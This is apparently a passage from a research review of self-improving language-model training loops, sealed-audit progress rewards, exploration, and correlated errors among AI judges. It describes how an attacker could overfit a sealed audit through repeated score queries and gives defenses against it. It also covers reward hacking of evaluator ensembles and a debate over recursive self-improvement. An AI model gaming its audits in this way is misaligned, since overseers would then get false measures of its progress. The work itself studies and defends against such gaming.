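- A parking lot has motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. How many cars are there?

The questions share few words, but both lead to the same two equations and the same answer, 12. BLEU therefore counts one exercise as two different ones. This is the opposite of the warehouse learner's mistake, which was to treat different objects as the same.

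Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was essentially a duplicate of one from an earlier round. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent. They told GPT-4o to answer "duplicate" when in doubt, so both figures may be too high, but that would not explain the increase.

Another measure of variety proved misleading. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the number of different word pairs in R-Zero's questions. This number fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, but the questions became far longer during the recovery. A longer question contains more word pairs even if its content isn't new.

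R-Diverse changes both the scope of the penalty and the way it measures similarity:

1. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names such as *x* in place of rabbits or cars.
2. A second outside model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar procedures get similar lists.
3. The Challenger loses reward if the list is too close to those of other questions in the batch, to any single question from earlier rounds, or to the average of all earlier ones.
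4. The Solver's training data include about 30 percent old questions, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

With these changes, the 4B model's mathematics average rose in each of five rounds and reached 52.59. With R-Zero, the average had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round, about where it started. An 8B model reached 56.46 with R-Diverse, while with R-Zero it peaked at 54.69 and then fell to 53.1.

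In R-Diverse, the Solver's agreement with itself still sets the difficulty and the labels, but two models that take no part in the training now determine which questions count as alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not work in subjects where it is hard to express a solution as a program.

### Why the scores fell

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of R-Zero's decline, although the Solver was learning from more and more of them. Their 0.6B model started to decline when about 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49 percent. This shows that no single error rate triggers the decline, but wrong labels could still be a cause, since a small model may tolerate fewer errors than a large one.

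Harder questions alone don't explain it either. R-Diverse's questions also became harder, and its first-round Solver got 55 percent of the first round's questions right but only 41 percent of the fifth round's. R-Diverse's benchmark scores still kept rising.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the decline is due to model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses variety or exaggerates its own biases. R-Diverse also used questions and labels from the model itself, but it showed no decline in five rounds. If collapse is the cause, the harm probably comes from the loss of variety rather than from self-made data itself.

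Loss of variety is the best-supported explanation, because the outcome changed when Li and colleagues changed the variety of questions. Their repair had two parts, a memory of earlier rounds and a measure of skill, and either one alone prevented most of the damage. The 4B model scored 49.62 without the memory and 50.50 without the measure of skill. However, a different mix of questions may also change the share of correct labels, so these tests do not show how much of the benefit came from variety alone.

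### Adding something from outside the Solver

Other designs replace part of the loop with information that the Solver did not produce. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes small programs and inputs, and a computer runs them. The result is correct by definition, so the labels don't get worse as the questions get harder. In Li and colleagues' comparison, however, the 4B model's mathematics average reached 46.42, below R-Zero's peak of 49.07. Reliable labels are of limited help if the questions cover a narrow range of tasks, and this method can pose only questions that can be answered by running code.

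Yu and colleagues instead added examples written by people. Their system, R-Few, shows the Challenger zero to five of these at a time, and the Solver trains on them alongside the Challenger's questions. The researchers drew either 1 percent (about 2,300) or 5 percent (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000 examples. The table gives their average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

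| | Source of outside information | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Answers taken from a large set of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

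With the 8B model, R-Few used 5 percent of the examples and did slightly better than General-Reasoner, which uses ordinary training on all of them. With the 4B model and the same share of examples, R-Few closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner. R-Few's questions also remained stable in length and variety. Examples from one subject mostly improved performance in that subject, so developers can use them to steer what the model learns.

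#### Several solvers and a trained judge

R-Zero gives the Challenger no reward for a question if its single Solver gives the same answer ten times, even if that answer is wrong. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, instead reward the Challenger when different solvers disagree. They used one trained Solver at two levels of randomness, plus a smaller model from another family. If the trained Solver always answers A at both levels and the smaller model always answers B, the Challenger earns a substantial reward.

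This raised scores by an average of 1.34 points on competition mathematics but lowered them by 0.60 on simpler word problems. The new version had one more round of Challenger training than the R-Zero model they compared it with, which may explain part of the gain. They ran only that one round, so they do not know whether the method prevents a later decline. An error that all the solvers share would still earn no reward, and the labels still came from a majority vote.

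Voting is of little use for tasks such as creative writing, where two good answers rarely match. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a reward model called the Judge. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers score low, and the Solver gets a higher reward when they score high. The Judge's score is also a shared signal, because it is used both to select the questions and to grade the answers.

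Chu and colleagues therefore avoid training the Judge on its own scores. They give it pairs of answers and label one as better based on how each was made. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has been trained to answer. In the other, an answer built from subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

These assumptions are only partly true. Chu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in each pair. In the first kind of pair, it preferred the Solver's answer 88 percent of the time in round one and about 66 percent later. In the second kind, it preferred the answer built from subtasks 21 percent of the time in round one, more than half the time from round four, and 70 to 80 percent later on. In Claude's judgment, then, the labels for the second kind of pair were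 wrong more often than right in the early rounds.

J-Zero nevertheless improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same tests. The first column of results covers tasks with definite answers, and the second covers open-ended tasks.

| 4B model | Definite answers | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a Judge that never changes | 52.72 | 16.37 |
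| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With a fixed Judge, J-Zero achieved about 82 percent of its full gain on questions with definite answers and 60 percent on open-ended tasks. Chu and colleagues used an existing reward model as the Judge, so J-Zero began with a good deal of outside information despite the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle. Training the Judge mattered most after the third round, when the fixed-Judge version stopped improving.

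#### Using the model's own confidence

By contrast, *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds nothing from outside the model. The model judges its own questions and answers, and each judgment affects training in proportion to the model's confidence in it, so a wrong judgment made with full confidence keeps its full weight. If the model rates a question as fully valid with a confidence of 0.9 and judges an answer to it with a confidence of 0.5, that answer gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

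The method had a higher average than R-Zero in general reasoning on all four models tested, but the gains varied widely. One model with 3 billion parameters went from 54.55 to 62.45, and one with 0.6 billion went from 46.60 to 86.50. Better weighting alone seems unlikely to explain the second result. On programming tasks, Absolute Zero was slightly ahead on two of the four models, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the reliability of running code.

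### The same problem with images

*VisPlay* (2025) applies the Challenger–Solver method to models that answer questions about pictures, using unlabeled images. It reports consistent gains in accuracy on all three models it tested. But Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* that the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds. They attribute the drop to the fact that VisPlay, like R-Zero, rewards questions that the Solver is unsure about, and a majority vote is least reliable on those.

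In one system, the model first turns each image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colors and positions. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer. If the question is how many mugs are in the picture, for example, the program counts the mugs on the list. The model checks each fact behind the answer separately, with a yes or no.

Human raters found 94 percent of these answers correct, compared with 76 percent of the majority-vote labels. Average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 2.3 to 3.2 points, depending on model size, while VisPlay changed them by less than 0.3 points in either direction. For the smallest model, the gain grew to 3.84 points over three rounds.

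The program always counts correctly, but the record it counts from may be wrong. The same model writes and checks the record, so if it mistakes a bowl for a mug both times, the wrong count will become a label. Asking about one fact at a time makes such mistakes less common because each question is easier.

### Would automated AI research only improve its own test scores?

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to develop better ones. If these systems eventually do all the work, from choosing an idea to judging the result, a laboratory could become a very large closed learning loop. People disagree about whether its progress would be real.

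Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated data center of AI researchers would mostly get better at its own tests. The argument has three steps:

1. AI systems become good at what they practice. Developers now build many practice tasks one at a time, to fix particular weaknesses, and Reed sees little evidence that this training carries over to unrelated skills.
2. For most work, companies have descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. A biography of a president is not practice at winning elections. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.
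3. Simulation cannot supply the missing practice. The laboratory has no way to tell whether a simulated task resembles the real one, and some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until somebody offers it to them.

Reed's best evidence is about a test of how well AI systems fix software problems. The software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so a laboratory could raise its score without producing more work that anyone would use.

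By contrast, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that each improvement in AI could speed up further research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario in which companies run millions of AI researchers in parallel instead of competing for a few expensive people. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of it AI.

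In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) responds to doubts like Reed's about tests by accepting that every benchmark has flaws but relying on the trend across many of them. Clark also thinks models may become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new ideas. Agreement among many tests is good evidence if their flaws differ, but weaker if they share one, such as covering only tasks that a computer can grade. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers already see the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see people using better tools.

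The self-play experiments give some support to each side. R-Zero improved on benchmarks it had never trained on, and practice in mathematics also raised its general reasoning scores, so a closed loop can improve a model on more than the questions it writes for itself. But the gains soon ended, and nothing in the loop's own signal indicated beforehand that they would.

A real laboratory is also much less closed than R-Zero. It can run programs, check proofs and train small models to see whether an idea works, and the results don't depend on what the AI researcher believes. Reed's argument is therefore weakest for mathematics, programming and much of AI research, and strongest for work whose success depends on how people respond, such as running a company. The main disagreement is about how much skill at the first kind of work carries over to the second.

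Reed argues that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method is best, even for AI systems that might need little practice because they could learn new jobs very quickly after leaving the laboratory. A laboratory could partly meet this need by withholding whole subjects from training and measuring how fast a model learns them. That would work only for subjects where the laboratory already has good data, which Reed argues do not exist for most jobs.

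If Reed is right, organizations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realize, and policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally. Eth and Davidson's view implies instead that the most important advances could happen inside a company before anyone outside has used the result.

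## What a second signal can repair

The self-play systems that kept improving used something outside the Solver, such as a separate coding model or a trained judge. A designer can add outside information to a loop when scoring the learner's progress, choosing its data, or deciding what its model can represent. Each remedy has drawbacks, and fixing one part of the loop often leaves the others unchanged.

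### Scoring progress on a sealed audit

Schmidhuber's progress reward pays an agent for predicting better, but an agent that measures progress on data it chose can improve there and get worse elsewhere. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measure progress on a held-out audit instead. If *L*(θ) is the average loss on the audit of a model with parameters θ, the reward at step *t* is

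*r*ₜ = *L*(θₜ₋₁) − *L*(θₜ)

The audit is sealed, meaning that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect its cases and learns only the score.

When we add up the rewards, every loss except the first and the last cancels. For example, if the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, rises to 1.8, then falls to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They sum to 0.8, which is the overall improvement.

The negative reward is essential. If the designer replaced it with zero, the same path would earn 1.1. An agent could then go back and forth between 1.5 and 1.8 forever, collecting 0.3 each time it relearned what it had forgotten. In a test of such a cycle, the rewards added up to 1.42 when negative values were replaced with zero, although the model had become slightly worse on the audit.

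Noise cannot produce endless reward either. A model that starts by giving blue objects a 90 percent chance of a 1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits on them. No model can get that loss below 1 bit, so the agent can earn at most 0.74 bits from them. Measuring progress on the agent's own data removes these guarantees. In one experiment, progress measured that way was about 30, while progress on the audit was about 0.7.

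A real audit has a limited number of cases, so its average loss differs somewhat from the true average. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. Mittal and Gupta prove that the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, with one Δ for the starting model and one for the final model. The number of steps in between doesn't matter. If the agent can reach *N* models, the loss lies between 0 and *R*, and the audit has *n* randomly drawn cases, then with probability 1 − δ

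Δ ≤ *R* × √(ln(2*N*/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

For a million models, a maximum loss of 4.6 and 95 percent confidence, 2Δ is at most 1.2 with 512 cases and 0.12 with 51,200. A tight guarantee therefore requires many labels that the learner can never train on. Training a large neural network can also produce far more than a million possible models, including some that have memorized the audit. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a 24-case audit, it appeared to improve by 2.39 on the audit but got worse by 1.50 on new cases.

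Mittal and Gupta use the audit reward to measure progress and a separate rule, EXP3, to choose what the agent studies next. EXP3 raises the weight of data sources that have earned reward and keeps a small chance of picking any source. The guarantee comes entirely from the reward, since EXP3 would optimize for a misleading reward just as efficiently.

The test used 24 families of grid puzzles with learnable rules and eight that were pure noise. Each reward in the table's first four rows guided the same allocation rule.

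| What guided the choice of puzzles | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the audit | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Nothing (equal chances) | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Knowing which puzzles were learnable | 39.1% | 0% |

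The audit reward was much better than prediction error but only about one point better than choosing puzzles at random. There was little to gain, since even perfect knowledge of which puzzles were learnable added just 1.5 points. The agent still spent more than a fifth of its training on noise.

Repeated scores can leak information about a sealed audit. An agent could change one prediction at a time, keep the changes that raise its score, and gradually fit the audit's particular cases. In Mittal and Gupta's test, an attacker that could request 8,000 scores on a 200-case audit made its progress look 3.24 higher than it was on fresh cases. This exceeded the calculated allowance of 1.64, which no longer holds once an attacker can tailor models to the audit.

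Scoring each model on a fresh subsample cut the gap to 1.37. The gap fell to zero with any of three other defenses: rounding the scores, releasing only one, or using the Ladder method, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. These defenses also give an honest learner less feedback, because a rounded score can hide a small but real improvement.

An audit can only reveal errors on the kinds of cases it contains. When circles became scarce in the warehouse, the learner's signal improved while its predictions got worse. An audit of red objects with the natural share of circles would have given a reward of −0.03. An audit drawn from the same supplier as the training data would have contained almost no circles and shown an improvement. Even a good audit gives only a total, so it would not show that shape was the cause. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their result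 does not guarantee that an audit covers everything its users care about.

### Reserving some observations for random draws

Another remedy is to draw a share ε of the learner's observations at random from the whole population and let the acquisition rule choose the rest. Suppose a hidden kind makes up a fraction *f* of the population and the acquisition rule never picks it. Each observation then has a chance of ε*f* of being the hidden kind, and the chance of missing it in all *n* observations is

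(1 − ε*f*)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1, *f* = 0.01 and *n* = 3,000, this chance is about 5 percent. In general, reducing the chance to 5 percent takes about 3/(ε*f*) observations, so a kind that is ten times rarer needs 30,000.

In the first case, the learner gives up 300 observations that its acquisition rule would have chosen. The sacrifice can be greater outside a laboratory. A lender would have to approve some applicants who seem likely to default, and a beekeeper would have to open some hives that look dangerous. The draws must also come from the whole population, not just from cases that have passed a filter.

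Choosing some cases at random gives every case some chance of selection, which importance weighting requires. The learner needs only a way to sample the cases it will face, whereas R-IDeA needs a description of them. If the learner records its prediction for each random case before seeing the answer, those cases also give a fair estimate of its current error.

A learner can see a case without recognizing it as different. In the example above, the learner can expect to see the hidden kind only about three times. Suppose the hidden kind is circles, which always give 0, and everything else gives 1. If the learner records shape, three circles are enough to recognize them as different, because the odds of the only three zeros in 3,000 results falling on the only three circles by luck are about one in 4.5 billion. If it records only color, it can't explain the three zeros, and seeing thirty more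 circles wouldn't help.

### Letting the model grow

The learner may therefore need a model that can expand. Many reinforcement-learning agents store an estimated value for each state in their model, so they have no estimate to use when they reach a state outside it. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent adds the new state to its model and gives it the average value of the states already there.

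They prove an upper bound on the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for similar agents that know every state from the start. But learning about new states adds a term to the bound. With *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, the added term is about √(*HS*/*A*) times as large as the usual one, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 states, four actions and ten steps, it is about 16 times as large.

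The proof relies on strong assumptions. One, the "homeland condition," is that unknown states are very probably no more valuable than the average known state. The agent explores by keeping an optimistic estimate of each state's value, and the average might be too low for an unusually good unknown state.

Another assumption is that every action in every state has at least a small chance of leading to any other state. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps and 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at least 0.4 percent. The chance of missing a particular state in the first 1,000 steps is then at most 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. This is the same calculation as for the random share, except that the randomness comes from the environment. The assumption fails for a robot that must cross one room to reach the next.

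The agent must also recognize a new state as new. An agent that records only color cannot distinguish a red circle from any other red object. The method can add missing states to the list, but it cannot separate states that the agent has already merged.

#### Adding a component when the fit is poor

Some models grow when their predictions fail. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that collects rewards at four places in a maze, always in the same order. The places change between blocks of trials. The agent keeps a set of maps that link the four steps to places, and adds a map when the expected log likelihood of its observations under the current one drops below −5. When blocks repeated, the agent could reuse its old maps and learned faster than an agent that relearned a single map each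 time, but the two did about equally well when every block was new.

This trigger is again an internal signal, since the model calculates how well its own maps fit. It works when a change makes the old map fail badly, but a missing distinction can be much harder to detect. The warehouse learner gives a red object a 20 percent chance of a 0, so each circle has a log likelihood of −1.6. Even after circles become scarce and that chance falls to 2 percent, the log likelihood is only −3.9. If a single circle could cross the threshold, the learner would also add components in the other warehouse, where red objects give 0 by chance, regardless of shape.

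The model can also grow only in ways its designers provided for. In a harder version of the maze task, the second and fourth rewards were in the same place, so the agent had to remember where it had come from to know where to go next. Agents struggled when they treated the two visits as the same. Van de Maele and colleagues solved this by giving the agent two copies of each step, which it could learn to use for different visits. The trigger could not have added these copies, because it adds maps, not steps.

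An agent that considers several models also needs a rule for when to switch. Friston and colleagues use a threshold on the evidence for a simpler model. A threshold of 16 natural units corresponds to odds of about nine million to one. A lower threshold lets the agent switch sooner, but they acknowledge that the agent could jump to conclusions and may not select the best model.

### When the partition is too fine

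A model that splits too readily leaves too little data in each cell. With 50 observations of blue objects in one cell, uncertainty about the average adds 0.005 to the squared error of 0.25. If the learner divides them into ten equal cells by some irrelevant feature, the added error is 0.05. With 50 cells of one observation each, it is 0.25, which doubles the squared error to 0.5.

Even a real distinction may not be worth recording at first. Suppose one in ten blue objects is of a kind for which 60 percent of tests give a 1, compared with 50 percent for the rest. Recording the difference would eventually reduce the squared error by 0.0009. But the learner would have to estimate two averages instead of one, and with fewer than about 270 observations, the extra estimation error would be larger than that reduction.

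Cells can be merged as well as split. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that adds a component when none of the existing ones explains a new event well enough. Every 500 frames, the agent also tries merging pairs of components. For example, it might begin with a separate component for each place where a ball hit the bottom of the screen and the agent lost points, then merge them into a general rule that the ball must not hit the bottom.

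Without merging, the average total reward over 10,000 steps fell from 190 to 45 in one game and from 206 to 48 in another. But in a third game, the average was higher without merging (−34 compared with −68), though results varied widely between runs. In that game, merging early had reduced how much information the agent expected to gain from exploring, so it explored less. A learner that merges too early can therefore lose a useful distinction and then stop collecting the data that would restore it.

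In *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, Walsh (2026) simulated the trade-off between coarse and fine models. An agent judged a hidden yes-or-no fact from two noisy sources, and could act, abstain, or take a penalty to check a third source. The available warning signs were a narrow margin, conflict between the sources, and poor data quality. Versions of the agent differed in how much of this information they kept when choosing what to do.

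| What the agent kept | Total utility | Accuracy when it acted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 14,858 | 84% |
| One combined warning | 16,016 | 85% |
| All three separately | 16,176 | 87% |
| More detail when the stakes were higher | 17,467 | 86% |

Keeping the most detail gave the best accuracy but not the highest utility. Walsh attributes this partly to experience being spread over too many situations. However, the simulation also penalized the agent for keeping detail, and with 50,000 trials and only eight combinations of warnings, that penalty may account for much of the lower utility. Walsh also told the agent in the last row what the current stakes were, an advantage that a real learner might lack.

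### When two signals are really independent

Every remedy so far works only if the added signal can be right when the original is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often a second check fails to do this. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that two checkers accept a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

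*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 percent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Making the checkers more accurate can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

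Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 language models. They used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activations, then compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. The correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent rather than 9.8. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Reading activations instead of written answers did reduce false agreement, from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, but only because the classifiers made fewer errors. Those errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the written answers.

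Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

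The panel's apparent precision can make this worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces random noise to 29 percent of one evaluator's, but leaves almost all the bias, because it removes only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

As with reward models, disagreement does not reveal the shared part of the error. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined programs that simulate how people in different countries answer questions, and found that 58 percent of the variance in the programs' errors was common to all the programs. Subtracting an estimate of the common error made the answers more accurate but did not change the disagreement scores.

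Logical checks can sometimes reveal a shared error without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one of each pair had to be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger." If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Models trained to be consistent make mostly the second kind of error, so the test is weakest for the models people would most want to use.

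A second signal can repair a blind spot only if it depends on something the first leaves out. A record of colors and outcomes looks the same in both warehouses, so a committee of a hundred different programs with only that record would not help.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore recommends using outside references that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models. In the warehouse, a scale would be a useful second instrument if circles weighed more than squares. If they weighed the same, its readings would be independent of color but couldn't be used to tell the shapes apart.
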